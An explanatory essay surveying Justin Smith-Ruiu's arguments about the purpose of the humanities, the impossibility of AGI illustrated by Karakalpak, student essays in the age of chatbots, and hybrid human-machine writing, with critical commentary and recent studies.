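# Justin E. H. Smith (Justin Smith-Ruiu) on AI, Writing and the Future of the Humanities

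## Justin Smith-Ruiu and his idea of the humanities

Justin Smith-Ruiu, who published as Justin E. H. Smith until 2023, is an American-Canadian historian and philosopher of science. He was born in Reno, Nevada, in 1972 and teaches at Université Paris Cité. Much of his scholarly work concerns the German philosopher and mathematician G. W. Leibniz (d. 1716), including *Divine Machines* (2011), a book on Leibniz and the sciences of life. He also writes for a wider public, notably in *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is* (2022), which places the internet in a much longer history. More recently he has written about generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images after training on large collections of human work) and what it means for language, writing and the university.

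Most of these essays appeared in The Hinternet, which he began in the autumn of 2020 as a personal newsletter on Substack. It became a "magazine" in the autumn of 2024, and The Hinternet's *Hurricane Hélène Is Back!* cited a new header in the display settings as proof of the change. The magazine is full of jokes. Its masthead names Smith-Ruiu as founding editor, lists Pliny the Elder among the "eternal editors" and describes a fictional publication with only fictional readers. Some of what the magazine prints is machine-made. He also founded the Hinternet Foundation, an educational nonprofit. Lapham's Quarterly still called the magazine The Hinternet on 18 November 2026, when it introduced Smith-Ruiu's *Voices* (2026) and mentioned The Oort Cloud Review, a separate new journal from the same team.

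The essays that bear most directly on AI and the humanities are these. Several are open in full only to paying subscribers.

- Autumn 2024: *Hurricane Hélène Is Back!*, with the first appearance of a feature on AI, "A.I. Kills Me!"
- 23 March 2025: *"AGI" Is Impossible*, on artificial general intelligence, a system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can
- 29 March 2025: *Can the Humanities Survive?*
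- 6 April 2025: *The Death of the University*, a continuation of the previous essay
- 13 April 2025: *Creative Humanities*, on education in a "post-university era"
- 8 March 2026: *A Third Way for the Humanities*, with the subtitle "A Declaration"
- April 2026: *How Humanists Helped Wreck the Humanities*, a shorter version of the Declaration
- 18 November 2026: *Voices: The Future of the Humanities*, in Lapham's Quarterly

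### Who wrote the Declaration

The Hinternet's *A Third Way for the Humanities* is the fullest statement of what Smith-Ruiu thinks the humanities are for, but its byline in the site's archive is "Hinternet Editorial Board", not his name. It is written in the first person plural throughout, and one aside refers to "many of us involved in writing this Declaration".

About a month later, most of the same text was circulating as *How Humanists Helped Wreck the Humanities* (2026), with Smith-Ruiu as sole author and "we" changed to "I". Intervention, a Nigerian website, reposted this version on 12 April and credited its note on the author to "THE", which commonly stands for Times Higher Education, though this does not establish where the essay first ran. The second version is shorter and somewhat milder. A long passage on gender studies has been cut to a few questions, capitalism's "running-dogs"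 have become its "lackeys", and the Western supremacists are no longer "hicks". The account of what the humanities are for is nearly word for word the same. Lapham's Quarterly also treated the Declaration as Smith-Ruiu's work. It seems fair to attribute the argument to him and the ruder asides to the board.

### A changed person

Smith-Ruiu argues that the humanities are either a practice of self-cultivation "or they are nothing", and that they do not exist to produce "research results". Self-cultivation is the gradual forming of a person through taking in and mastering works of culture. On this view, a department that publishes a great many articles but does not change its students has produced nothing that matters.

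The works have to be strange for this to happen. Most of what humanists study comes from outside the world they were born into, so it will not at first be "relatable". Smith-Ruiu considers this an advantage. He seems to think that a book which matches a reader's experience leaves the reader's perspective unchanged, whereas someone who has mastered a Mesopotamian epic can look at their own world from the perspective of another. This frees the reader from the horizons of mass culture, from "the eternal vapidity of the present", and from a life of going "now here, now there, simply because that is what one does".

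Freedom in this sense is something like owning one's purposes, which means knowing why one does a thing and being able to see a reason for doing another. This takes more than the absence of interference. Nobody is born with this freedom or inherits culture by blood. Each person has to acquire them afresh, so Smith-Ruiu draws the democratic conclusion that a miner has as good a claim to Homer as a professor has. He points out that Yorkshire coal miners used to read Homer and Shakespeare together for pleasure.

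The same premise counts against inherited pride. Villagers in Anatolia have told him that the early Greek philosophers of Miletus were "Turks". He finds this endearing, and also what one should expect from people without a humanistic education. An education that leaves students with the equivalent belief about their own ancestors has therefore failed at its one task.

### The student in Florence

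Smith-Ruiu's main example is an American student on a semester abroad in Florence. When the professor of her introductory Italian class briefly discussed Michelangelo or Dante, she complained to the program director that he was wasting class time on eccentric interests. She thought Italian was for ordering panini. In Smith-Ruiu's account, her degree was put together from words like "leadership" and "sustainability", she chose Florence over Barcelona as hastily as she would choose between two electives, and she dimly sensed that "Italian" ought to appear on LinkedIn. "The student has no freedom," he concludes. "Freedom has to be cultivated." He does not blame her, because he thinks the institutions failed her.

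The case fits the theory well in one respect. Nobody forced the student to go to Italy, but if Smith-Ruiu is right about her, she could not have said why she was there, and a longer list of destinations would not have helped. But the story is second-hand, and the argument depends on his conjecture that she did not know her own reasons. Her complaint suggests that she knew what she wanted from the class and noticed that she was not getting it, so even if her aim was a poor one, it seems to have been her own.

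A syllabus with Dante on it is, at first, one more imperative imposed on the student from outside. Smith-Ruiu sees that his view will look paradoxical, since most people now think tradition limits self-realization. His answer has to be that freedom comes at the end of the process. On this view, a student who reads Dante under instruction may later recognise the reading as her own, and one who resents the very name is in no position to judge. This is coherent, and most parents rely on something like it. But it requires the student to trust the teacher first, which is reasonable only if students usually do come to see the reading as their own.

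Smith-Ruiu gives no evidence on that point. He prefers anecdotes on principle. He tells readers to find the data elsewhere even for the collapse of the humanities, and he regards the special authority of data as a symptom of the trouble. But his anecdote is about someone Dante never reached, and one about a graduate Dante had freed would have been better evidence.

### Gilgamesh, the *Odyssey* and the lullaby

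In discussing what students should read, Smith-Ruiu defends the canon, the set of works that a tradition treats as its common points of reference. He defends it as he would defend dividing history into periods. "Antiquity" and "the Middle Ages" are not a final account of the past, but nobody can make sense of it without some such scheme. Canonical works similarly serve as "commonly recognized beacons".

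He thinks most of these works are truly great, but their standing also owes a good deal to luck. *Gilgamesh* is a composite of a common Mesopotamian narrative, and people can read it because certain clay tablets happened to survive. Other tablets lay in worse conditions, and he doubts that the stories on them were any less great. The *Odyssey* was an oral tradition for centuries before anyone wrote it down. The Bosniak guslars, singers of heroic tales in the Balkan highlands, used many of the same epithets and memory aids to much the same effect, and Smith-Ruiu sees no obvious reason to rank Homer above them. In the Declaration he calls the criteria of greatness largely "taphonomical", a word from the study of how remains decay or fossilize. Greatness builds up over a work's long history of reception, often through accidents nobody could have predicted when it was new.

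Smith-Ruiu thinks a lost tablet was probably great, which would be impossible if works became great only through centuries of readers. His argument therefore needs two senses of "great". One is imagination and craft, which are widespread and which lost or unwritten works have too. The other is the status of a common reference point, which is rare because it takes survival and generations of readers. (*Gilgamesh* illustrates survival better than reception, since the tablets lay buried until the nineteenth century.) A canon records the second kind of greatness. That so many later writers knew the *Odyssey* is a good reason to read it, but it doesn't show that the Greeks were a superior people. Smith-Ruiu can therefore defend the canon and still mock the people with Greek statues as profile pictures, who could not explain what makes such a statue better than a Benin bronze.

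For Smith-Ruiu, the humanities include more than books. He quotes Leibniz, who predicted in 1704 that languages would eventually "take the place of books", as "the most ancient monuments of mankind". From Leibniz he traces a line through J. G. Herder, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, to the folklore of the Brothers Grimm, the anthropology of Franz Boas and the ethnomusicology of Alan Lomax. On this account, lullabies, craft traditions and *byliny* (Russian oral epics) belong to the humanities as fully as Dante does.

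These heroes complicate his opening denial. The Grimms, Boas and Lomax collected, compared and published, and their work produced research results, among other things. Smith-Ruiu himself praises the "concrete attainments" of the humanities as *Wissenschaft*, the German word for systematic scholarship. "Or they are nothing" is too strong if he means it literally. He could still make the milder claim that scholarship in the humanities is worth having because it can form a person.

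### Books and friends

A reader who commented beneath the Declaration noted that if the humanities are a practice of self-cultivation, nobody needs an organization to pursue them, since a lifetime of reading and reflection would do. The commenter granted that this is less simple than it sounds and that company and encouragement help, but had found that reading with friends could provide both without "yet another non-profit corporation". The remark was pointed, because the Declaration calls for new institutions and appeals for donations to one of them.

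Smith-Ruiu can concede a good part of this. The coal miners in his example were friends who read together, and in *Can the Humanities Survive?* he expected the humanities to carry on for a good while in "a deinstitutionalized virtual space". But friends canneasily provide the first push. He thinks students typically arrive without knowing that a humanistic tradition exists, and people do not look for something they have never heard of. The student in Florence would not have started a Dante reading group. Reading groups also depend on other people's work. Friends can enjoy *Gilgamesh* together because Assyriologists learned Akkadian and pieced the tablets together, which takes more than spare evenings. The objection is therefore strong for adults who already want to read, much weaker for the young, and weaker still for the upkeep of the texts, although on this last point the reply relies on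 the scholarly production that Smith-Ruiu puts second.

### The case from usefulness

Another challenge to Smith-Ruiu's idea of the humanities was directed at Jennifer Frey, a philosopher and defender of the liberal arts. In late May 2026 she discussed their future on Ross Douthat's podcast, and a few weeks later N. Ángel Pinillos, also a philosopher, criticised her in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. Genealogies of Modernity's *Pathways, June 2026* (2026) recounts the exchange and lists Smith-Ruiu's essay as a separate item, but Frey's case resembles his. She appeals to the intrinsic value of humanistic study and to human freedom, and she invokes *paideia* and *Bildung*, the Greek and German words for education as the forming of a person.

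Pinillos, in *The Honest Case for the Humanities*, replies that an appeal to intrinsic value "cannot bootstrap itself", because it seems to assume its own conclusion. He heads one of the largest philosophy departments in the United States, and its enrolments are growing. If the humanities elsewhere attract too few students, he argues, it is because professors have failed to explain the value of their work, not because students are philistines or the culture has decayed. He thinks professors should point to the usefulness of the humanities, especially in an age of AI. One growing department does not show that Smith-Ruiu is wrong about the general decline, but it suggests that some students will come if they are given a reason they can understand.

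Frey published on her Substack a rebuttal that Genealogies of Modernity called excellent, and a debate between the two is apparently planned for January 2027. Words and Objects' *Conservation as counterculture* describes her own case for the humanities, which is that they form students' intellectual and moral habits. The essay objects that this defence is instrumental too, because it values the humanities for a beneficial effect of studying them.

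That objection also applies to Smith-Ruiu, for whom the effect is liberation, but it does little to weaken his position. He can agree that the humanities are good for something and still deny that they should be judged by the student's present purposes. Someone who defends the humanities as useful for what the student in Florence already wants would recommend only enough Italian to order lunch. To recommend Dante, that person must either show that Dante serves the student's existing aims or argue, as Smith-Ruiu does, that she would do well to acquire new ones.

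His account of freedom also raises the harder question of whether the many people in history who never had a humanistic education were free. He can say that people who never saw a book had epics and songs to master, so self-cultivation never depended on literacy. But he also says that members of traditional societies, such as the villagers in Anatolia, lack a humanistic education. If they are free anyway, freedom does not require the foreign works he prescribes. If they are not, he has to accept that most people who ever lived were unfree. He might answer that freedom comes in degrees and that knowing other people's worlds adds to it, which is a more modest and more plausible thesis than "The student has no freedom".

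## Language, experience and the student essay

Smith-Ruiu has suggested that AI could turn out to be good for the humanities. In the summer of 2024 he published *A Series of Small Apocalypses*, a long essay in Liberties on the real threats of AI. In the passage he reprinted for his own readers, in *"A Series of Small Apocalypses" Out Now in Liberties* (2024), he writes that the rise of the machines may finally free people from the metaphor of the mind as a machine. Education could then rest on experience, which we have no evidence that machines can have.

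He calls this a "delicious irony", and his reasoning seems to be roughly as follows. When only people could write a competent essay on Dante, it was easy to suppose that producing such essays was what a mind was for. Now that software can produce them too, apparently without experiencing anything, people may notice that they cared about the experience.

Someone who sees a machine do everything that used to require a mind can just as well conclude that minds were machines all along. By the following spring, Smith-Ruiu feared that a whole generation was concluding this. His more hopeful reading depends on the further premise that people, unlike machines, have experiences.

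He admits that he cannot prove it. He says there is no falsifiable evidence that human beings are capable of experience either, and that humanistic education has simply always assumed they are. This looks like a weakness in his argument, since he finds the evidence lacking in both cases but attributes experience only to humans. He could reply that each of us knows our own experience directly and that other people have bodies and histories much like ours, whereas a chatbot learned from human descriptions of experience and would talk about it whether or not it had any. That is a reasonable ground for treating the two differently, but it would not show that no future machine could have experience.

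An argument that starts from this assumption can therefore show what follows for teaching if students have experiences, but not that people have something machines will never have. Hardly anyone doubts that students have experiences. Even an administrator who closes a literature department accepts that its students feel something when they read, but thinks that what they feel isn't worth the money. So the admission does little to weaken Smith-Ruiu's case, but the assumption gives it little support, because he still has to argue that the experience is worth having.

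### Karakalpak and the unnamed village

In *"AGI" Is Impossible* (The Hinternet, 2025), Smith-Ruiu argues that an AI that cannot handle Karakalpak is not AGI. The usual definition of AGI, which he got from ChatGPT, includes "any intellectual task", and he counts speaking Karakalpak as such a task because people do it. He says this is not the old complaint that AI has no soul. Karakalpak is a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers, mostly in a province of Uzbekistan, and ChatGPT could not handle it in March 2025. ChatGPT helped him well enough with Russian and Latin, but with Karakalpak or Chuvash it repeated what he had just told it or offered examples that were really Turkish.

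So far this only means that AGI had not yet arrived. Smith-Ruiu then argues that Karakalpak has no clear boundaries. It shades into neighbouring languages, and there could easily be a village where it is undecided whether people speak Karakalpak or something else, and where they get by without a name for what they speak. Yet speaking as those villagers do is also something human beings do, and Smith-Ruiu denies that tasks become more real when more people perform them. "There is no Scala rerum of human tasks," he writes, meaning that no task ranks above another.

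Smith-Ruiu argues that even if engineers could quickly adapt the AI to the village, infinitely many such adaptations would remain. If a possible adaptation counted, an AI that knew only English would already be AGI, since engineers could add Chinese later. Villages contain households, and households contain bedrooms, so developers could never complete the list of tasks. Anyone who announces AGI must then either be wrong or have decided that some of what people do does not count. He considers this decision arbitrary, and also political because it favours languages with dictionaries and large written records over everything local and intimate.

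The reply about English confuses being retrained with learning on one's own. Engineers change a model when they retrain it on Chinese, but a linguist can learn the village's speech by spending a few months there, without anyone changing her. If an AI could learn that speech by listening and asking, it wouldn't need to finish the endless list, which no human could finish either, just as someone who can add doesn't need to have done every sum.

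### Karakalpak in 2026

Smith-Ruiu expected that by 2027 AI would competently analyze and translate a well-written sentence in Karakalpak, and he looked forward to the help. With 2027 a few weeks away, he seems to be mostly right about translation, but his prediction about grammar is harder to judge.

Shortly before he wrote, *TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) had tested a range of models on multiple-choice school questions in eight Turkic languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, scored 75.3% in Karakalpak, and GPT-4o scored 70.8%. But Claude scored 95.6% on physics questions written in Karakalpak and only 42.2% on questions about Karakalpak language and literature, where guessing would give about 25%. It could evidently process Karakalpak well enough to answer physics questions, but its knowledge of the language itself was rather limited. When models answered in Crimean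 Tatar, almost everything they wrote was a blend of Crimean Tatar and Turkish, which parallels his complaint about Turkish.

The most relevant tests from 2026 cover languages related to Karakalpak, so they allow only a guess about Karakalpak itself. For *No One-Size-Fits-All*, Karpov (2026) built translation systems for five of these languages and scored the output by chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. A small model with extra training reached 49.71 for Kazakh, a close relative of Karakalpak, and 46.94 for Bashkir. Chuvash had the lowest score, 39.47, which came from DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, with similar example sentences added to the prompt. Scores in this range usually mean a translation is usable but rough. Smith-Ruiu had already noticed in 2025 that DeepSeek was better than ChatGPT at such languages, and wondered whether this hinted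 at geopolitical ambitions. Karakalpak itself has a commercial translation engine, Tilmoch, though the praise for it in MultiLingual's *Uzbek, Kazakh and Karakalpak machine translation in CAT-Tools* is promotional.

Smith-Ruiu mainly wanted help with grammar, where the results are less encouraging. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested more than 50 models on 30 languages, including Kyrgyz, another relative. Models that translated competently did little better than chance at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the typical mistake was accepting an ungrammatical sentence. Linguists had selected the sentences because leading models found them hard, so models would presumably do better on ordinary text. With newer models, translation quality also suffers less for languages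 with little text online.

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), native speakers of Bashkir rated texts from six models and found large differences between them. AI judges were not sensitive enough to fluency in Bashkir. In 2027 AI will probably give Smith-Ruiu real help with his Karakalpak sentences, but he will probably still need a Karakalpak speaker to tell him when it is wrong.

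Burkert and colleagues also encountered his philosophical point. To mark answers right or wrong, they needed languages with a settled spelling, an authority that fixes the grammar, and educated speakers who broadly agree. They left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts, and they acknowledge that some of these choices are politically sensitive. The speech of the unnamed village would also have been excluded. But this limits what anyone can measure, and a model might handle the village's speech perfectly well without a benchmark to prove it.

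### The twins and the cow

Smith-Ruiu did not expect AI to master, by 2027 or later, what a word means to one particular five-year-old. In his example, twins on a drive through the countryside with their mother start calling the cows "bows", to rhyme with "cow". Their mother's face changes, in annoyance or delight, and they keep saying the word to see it change again.

A dictionary of the twins' language would record that "bow" means "cow" but leave out the game. Smith-Ruiu describes the missing part with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's term "metacommunication", which covers signals that frame a relationship or activity, such as play, rather than state facts. By shouting "Bow!", the twins tell their mother that a game is on, though none of them has a name for it. Smith-Ruiu also imagines lovers who say "I'm cleepy" for "I'm sleepy". Translating this as "I'm sleepy, and I love you" would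 spoil it, and a touch or a breath could have conveyed the second half just as well. Translation caused the same problem in an advertisement for sour pink sweets in France. It read "Ça Pink!", and because French law requires a translation of foreign words, the small print explained that the sweets sting and are pink.

He thinks these cases are the essence of language, and that contracts and board minutes are late, specialized uses of it. He appeals to a theory that speech began as grooming at a distance. Primates maintain their bonds by picking through each other's fur, and speech let our ancestors reassure each other without touching. On this theory, record-keeping would be a lucky by-product. Smith-Ruiu says only that he is "tempted to hypothesize" that most language is metacommunicative, and he is right to be cautious, since he doesn't measure how much of it is. His examples also give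 some reason to doubt this. "Bow" gets a reaction because the mother knows the word is "cow", and "cleepy" is sweet only to someone who knows "sleepy". Both games depend on a word's ordinary meaning, so it is hard to see that meaning as a side effect.

A chatbot that read a few lines of the conversation in the car would also work out what "bow" meant, and could probably guess why the twins were laughing. But it could not be their mother, whose face they were watching. The part of the argument that seems to me to hold up is that some of what people do depends on who does it, so having someone else do it better is no substitute.

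Smith-Ruiu partly concedes this at the end of the essay, where he imagines an AI that follows every whim through recording devices and neural implants. It would learn the rules of each private game as soon as the players did. He accepts that this would be AGI, which makes his title too strong, but objects that the constant presence of a third party would weaken the bonds that such games serve.

### What he conceded

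After readers objected, Smith-Ruiu concedes one point in a follow-up in The Hinternet. He now says that defenders of AGI mean a system that could in principle learn any intellectual task. Such a system need not already know Karakalpak, but on encountering the language it would have to work out its sounds and grammar and begin to converse, as a human linguist might. The same goes for a couple's private words, or for the potions a healer administers in secret in the mountains of Madagascar.

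This concedes more than he admits. The endless list of tasks was a problem only for a system that had to know them all in advance. The new definition also makes AGI partly testable, and less of a label that somebody decides to apply. *A Komi-Yazva–Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (2026), for example, describes a way to test how models translate a small language of the Urals after seeing few or no examples.

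Smith-Ruiu's fallback argument is about motive. He asks why people keep saying "can do" if they mean "could learn". He suspects ideology, because "can do" makes readers think of office workers filling in spreadsheets and forget the healer. The phrase may have that effect, but he got the definition he objects to from ChatGPT, and a loose definition is weak evidence of an ideology.

He rejects the other main criticism, which is that the definition referred to intellectual tasks and he had dropped the adjective by the time he reached the twins. "On this I can only double down," he writes. In his view people do not wish to perform intellectual tasks at all. They perform them because they wish to make a name for themselves, or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong. He points to Aaryan Shukla, a boy who had just won a world competition in adding four-digit numbers and was full of nerves and joy.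 He thinks anyone who talks about the adding alone has already separated it from the boy who wanted to do it.

That is a good description of Shukla, but it does not show that AGI is impossible, since a developer can say that AGI was only ever meant to cover the adding. Smith-Ruiu anticipated this answer in the first essay and said that his concern lay elsewhere. He thinks people underrate themselves rather than overrate machines, and that a generation that believes machines can do everything it does will see no choice but to surrender. In his view, people are at their best when they tease their mothers or murmur endearments to someone they love.

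He offers no evidence that young people believe this, and someone can expect a machine to do their job better without thinking of themselves as an information processor. Shukla's competition is somewhat reassuring, because calculators have been better than any child at addition for decades, and children still compete at it and care who wins. But a competition is visibly about the competitors, while at a university the student hands in a text and gets a grade for it, which makes it easier to lose sight of the student.

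### Why assign an essay?

Smith-Ruiu seems to have written almost nothing about student essays, cheating or exams, so the application to teaching is inferred from his other views. He makes one passing remark in the first AGI essay, listing the grading of term papers, along with dictionaries and spelling reforms, among the practices that make a single thing called "French" or "Russian" appear to exist.

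If grading teaches students to give up their own ways of talking for standard prose, a machine trained on enormous amounts of that prose will be very good at writing term papers. A lecturer in Times Higher Education's *Have chatbots killed the student essay?* describes receiving smooth, generic work that sounded like nobody in the class.

Whether delegating an essay defeats its purpose depends on what the essay was for. Sometimes people need a text and don't much mind where it comes from. In July 2024, Smith-Ruiu had several deadlines and no new essay for his subscribers, so he announced that he would let ChatGPT do his work and gave them a very long exchange with it about the spread I Can't Believe It's Not Butter. He compared its wit to that of a German academic attempting a joke in English. The delegation did little harm, because he only needed something to publish.

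A teacher who assigns an essay because writing it changes the student is in a different position. The student can have a machine write the essay, but the machine can't become educated on the student's behalf, just as it can't stand in for the twins' mother. If the humanities are a practice of self-cultivation, that change should be the main reason to assign essays.

Troy Jollimore, a philosopher and poet at California State University, Chico, gives almost exactly this account of why he assigns papers. "I don't actually need the essays," he writes in the extract in Daily Nous' *A Philosopher's Reflections on Teaching in a World with AI*. He sees them as a means of turning students into educated people. His students write a draft, get comments and revise, and although the paper improves, he cares more that the student does. He doubts that writing in class could replace this, because it leaves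 no time to mull over a sentence. Many students now hand in machine-written papers, and in Slashdot's *I Used to Teach Students. Now I Catch ChatGPT Cheats*, from March 2025, he complains that he teaches less and less and polices more and more. This would hardly surprise Smith-Ruiu, who says, in the essay Intervention reposted, that professors can still collect their pay but have lost any real hope of guiding students through the tradition.

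Jollimore's reason for writing one's own essay appeals only to a student who already wants the change. He says himself that nobody can really grasp the value of education from the outside. A commenter on Daily Nous, Animal Symbolicum, adds that universities reward grades and degrees, so a student who wants those benefits from delegating the writing. Another commenter, Michel, describes a student who answered an exam question on the philosopher David Lewis's "Truth in Fiction" with material on Lewis's modal realism, a different topic. The student had probably used a hidden device, and knew too little to see that the material was irrelevant.

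Teachers also use essays to find out what students can do. The lecturer in Times Higher Education wants to see how they find material and put an answer together, and a machine-written essay is no evidence of that. An oral exam might provide that evidence, but it would not give students the weeks of writing that an essay does.

The value of those weeks is an empirical question. Kathleen Arnold, a psychologist at Radford University, says in Scientific American's *ChatGPT Can Get Good Grades. What Should Educators Do about It?* that writing helps people connect concepts and remember what they have studied. She worries that students who outsource all their written work may be stunted in other subjects too. But this research is about writing in general, and does not settle what happens to a student who drafts with a chatbot, argues with it and rewrites the result. To find out, researchers would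 have to compare such students with others who wrote alone, and later test both groups without AI.

### Optional effort

Benjamin Breen, a historian at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argues in Res Obscura's *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder* that AI makes effort optional in higher education, when effort was the whole point. Students who never have writer's block miss the experience of getting past it, and they don't learn what a library is for without sometimes searching one in vain. He quotes a Columbia student who used AI to get through the university's demanding core curriculum and said that an Ivy League university was the best place to meet "your co-founder and your wife".

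That student is a harder case for Smith-Ruiu than the one in Florence, because he knew exactly why he was at Columbia. If he lacks freedom, it must be because he cannot see a reason to want anything else from it, and he had arranged things so that he never would.

Breen evidently wants effort to go into worthwhile work, such as the weeks on the Quran and Aquinas when he taught in that same curriculum. Effort alone isn't enough, since copying out a telephone directory takes effort too. He thinks using AI can sometimes require the worthwhile kind. After an earlier game about an apothecary in Mexico City in the 1680s, he has built one in which the player is the young Darwin on a Galápagos island in 1835 and has to use what Darwin knew to progress. Students would play it alongside an in-class essay and a discussion of the reading. Breen says that making these games was among the most challenging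 and enriching experiences of his last few years. His students may gain less, since they will only play the games.

Breen also admires an assignment by the historian of science D. Graham Burnett, who asked students at Princeton to discuss attention with ChatGPT and then edit and submit the conversation. Burnett called reading the results the most profound experience of his teaching career. Breen suspects that a class at an underfunded high school would get much less out of the assignment than Burnett's did, and he fears that AI will widen the gap between them.

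Smith-Ruiu says he regularly hears from young people in countries such as Egypt, Nigeria and India who have found his essays online, and who increasingly rely on machine translation to read them and to write to him. Some of them may be among the people who learn most from him, even though they never hand in any work. They get no grade, so they have nothing to gain by letting a machine do the thinking. But he can judge how much they have understood only from their letters, whereas a teacher would have asked for an essay.

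## Scholarly writing, machine writing and authorship

Students often learn to write essays in the style of journal articles, many of which Smith-Ruiu thinks are poor. In the Declaration, The Hinternet's editorial board complains of a "delirious proliferation" of peer-reviewed articles on subjects that belong in a personal or literary essay. It doubts that anyone reads them, possibly even the reviewers. Its example is a young professor's article about their own reasons for choosing a non-binary avatar in a video game. The board thinks this subject calls for a personal voice and does not suit the academic format of abstract, keywords and works cited.

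The board calls this a cargo cult. In the popular account of the original cargo cults, islanders in Melanesia built imitation airstrips after the Second World War, hoping that planes full of goods would come back. By this comparison, the professors copy the outward forms of scholarship without remembering what they were for. But the copying sometimes works, because where a dean counts articles, an article about an avatar can help its author get a job and an essay may not. The board blames "hyper-quantification" for much of the trouble, so it should find the professor's choice more rational than the comparison suggests.

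The board also attacks appeals to "the literature". Members of a field often reply to outside critics that they have not read the literature, by which, the board says, they mean the output of their own small community. On gender, the board asks whether the literature includes the Rig Veda, the Talmud and what the Lele of Congo think about twins. This is a fair complaint about narrow reading. The board does not object to citation itself, since it also scolds the same scholars for failing to cite the major works of anthropology and kinship studies.

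Shared formats let strangers check a claim and build on it, a purpose the board does not mention. An abstract lets readers decide in a minute whether an article bears on their problem. A reference lets them check the source and, if it says something else, correct one date or one reading without redoing the whole study. The Declaration, by contrast, quotes Leibniz on languages as monuments and gives the year, 1704, but not the work, so a reader who wants the context has to search for it.

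This reply does little to defend the article about the avatar, because nobody else can check why its author chose one. If the professor had interviewed fifty players, the scholarly apparatus would have been justified. The complaint therefore seems right about articles that contain nothing for another scholar to test, though the board gives only one unnamed example and doesn't estimate how common such articles are.

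Smith-Ruiu wants scholars to cultivate a voice of their own. In December 2025, The Hinternet nevertheless published an essay in favour of writing with machines.

### Justin Smith-Robot

*Beyond Interpassivity* (2025) is credited to "Justin Smith-Robot", a guest author whose biography reads "Beep beep boop boop". Smith-Robot admits that the magazine has repeatedly passed off AI-generated writing as human, but says it has more often passed off human writing as a machine's, which takes longer and, for now, usually gives better results. Either way, "the only thing that matters to us is the result", by which Smith-Robot means what a text does for its reader, such as amusing them or making them think. Its "ontogeny", or how it came into being, is supposed to be irrelevant. Smith-Robot predicts that hybrid writing, which a person and a machine compose together, will soon be normal and will acquire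 critical standards with as much integrity as any older ones.

The title refers to interpassivity, an idea that the Austrian philosopher Robert Pfaller proposed in 1996 and developed alongside the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek. Swales (2026), in *Interpassivity*, defines it as handing over one's enjoyment or belief, rather than one's work, to someone or something else. The standard example is canned laughter, which does the laughing for the viewer. In a text hosted by 16 Beaver Group, Žižek adds the mourners a rich man hires to weep at a funeral while he attends to business, and the Tibetan prayer wheel that prays while its owner thinks about something else.

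Having a chatbot write an essay does not quite fit the idea of interpassivity, since writing is work. It is closer to van Oenen's extension of the idea in *Interpassivity revisited*. He thinks that people worn out by constant demands to participate now delegate their activity too. He also discusses people who photocopy books they never read. They feel almost as if they had read the books, but they learn nothing from the copying. Going "beyond" interpassivity presumably means working with the machine when writing, and not simply letting it do the work.

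It is hard to say how much of this Smith-Ruiu believes, because Smith-Robot began as a villain. In *The 6,069 Fictions of Justin Smith-Ruiu*, La Torre traces the character to *Bun*, a serial that ran in the magazine from March to November 2024. In it the magazine's invented staff build a machine to impersonate Smith-Ruiu, and the machine boasts of being better than the original. The "real" Smith-Ruiu breaks into one instalment to warn that writers all over Substack are turning into bots. According to La Torre, he described the theme outside the fiction as "the existential threat to writing as a creative endeavor". A year later he had Smith-Robot argue that readers needn't ask where a text comes from.

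Smith-Ruiu also counts Mark Twain among The Hinternet's predecessors, because Twain refused to tell readers when he was making things up. The magazine's *The Nest* (2025) describes itself as "an entirely AI-generated text" prompted by the founding editor's writer's block. *In Chains* (September 2026) opens with a disclaimer saying that the staff had chloroformed the editor, put him in cold storage and left the writing to a faulty bot. A machine, or a person pretending to be one, may have written either piece.

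Readers can judge the essay's case for hybrid writing regardless of who makes it, so the robot persona matters less there. It matters more for the admission that the magazine mostly fakes its machines, because that is testimony, and its value depends on how far we trust the person behind it. Justin Smith-Ruiu does stand behind it, since the copyright line under the essay names him. It seems reasonable to treat the essay as a position he wants readers to take seriously, without assuming that he holds all of it.

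The jokes also count against the claim that a text's origin is irrelevant. In *In Chains*, the narrator reminisces about American fast-food restaurants and later becomes "a Welsh girl like me", because the bot is supposedly slipping from one contributor's voice to another's. A reader with no interest in who or what was writing would see only a continuity error. In *Error Message*, the novelist Chandler Klang Smith recalls being annoyed by the "I forced a bot" memes, in which a comedian wrote absurd scripts and presented them as a machine's, because it was unclear whether the reader was in on the joke. People's beliefs about a text's origin are often part of its effect on them, so a magazine that cares only about the effect still has to care about origin.

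### From bad jokes to blind tests

The 2024 dialogue about I Can't Believe It's Not Butter was a more open experiment, since subscribers knew which half was ChatGPT's. Smith-Ruiu asked subscribers whether they were impressed and held back his own reflections. His one verdict was that the machine had "a long, long way to go", at least in simulating wit. This was fair of ChatGPT-4 in mid-2024, but it is a poor guide to how readers have judged machine writing since.

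*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Readers compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing which was which. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the 28 readers with creative-writing training preferred the human versions by a factor of six to eight. The 516 general readers had no clear preference on style and somewhat preferred the AI versions on quality.

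The researchers then gave ChatGPT extra training on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. Trained readers, who had previously preferred the human writing, now chose the AI excerpt for quality about 58% of the time, and general readers chose it about 70% of the time. Both groups also preferred the AI by a wide margin for closeness to the author's style. The extra training seems to have removed the clichés that had made the AI text recognizable. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the earlier AI excerpts but only 3% of these. The median cost of imitating an author was $81.

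Such results vary considerably with the reader. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tries to explain why some studies favour machines and others people by treating readers as giving different weights to the same features of a text. General readers often prefer AI writing, in one experiment even to Shakespeare, while experts have mostly preferred human writing. The general readers in the study of the 50 authors hardly agreed with one another, so their preference is an overall tendency among people with different tastes.

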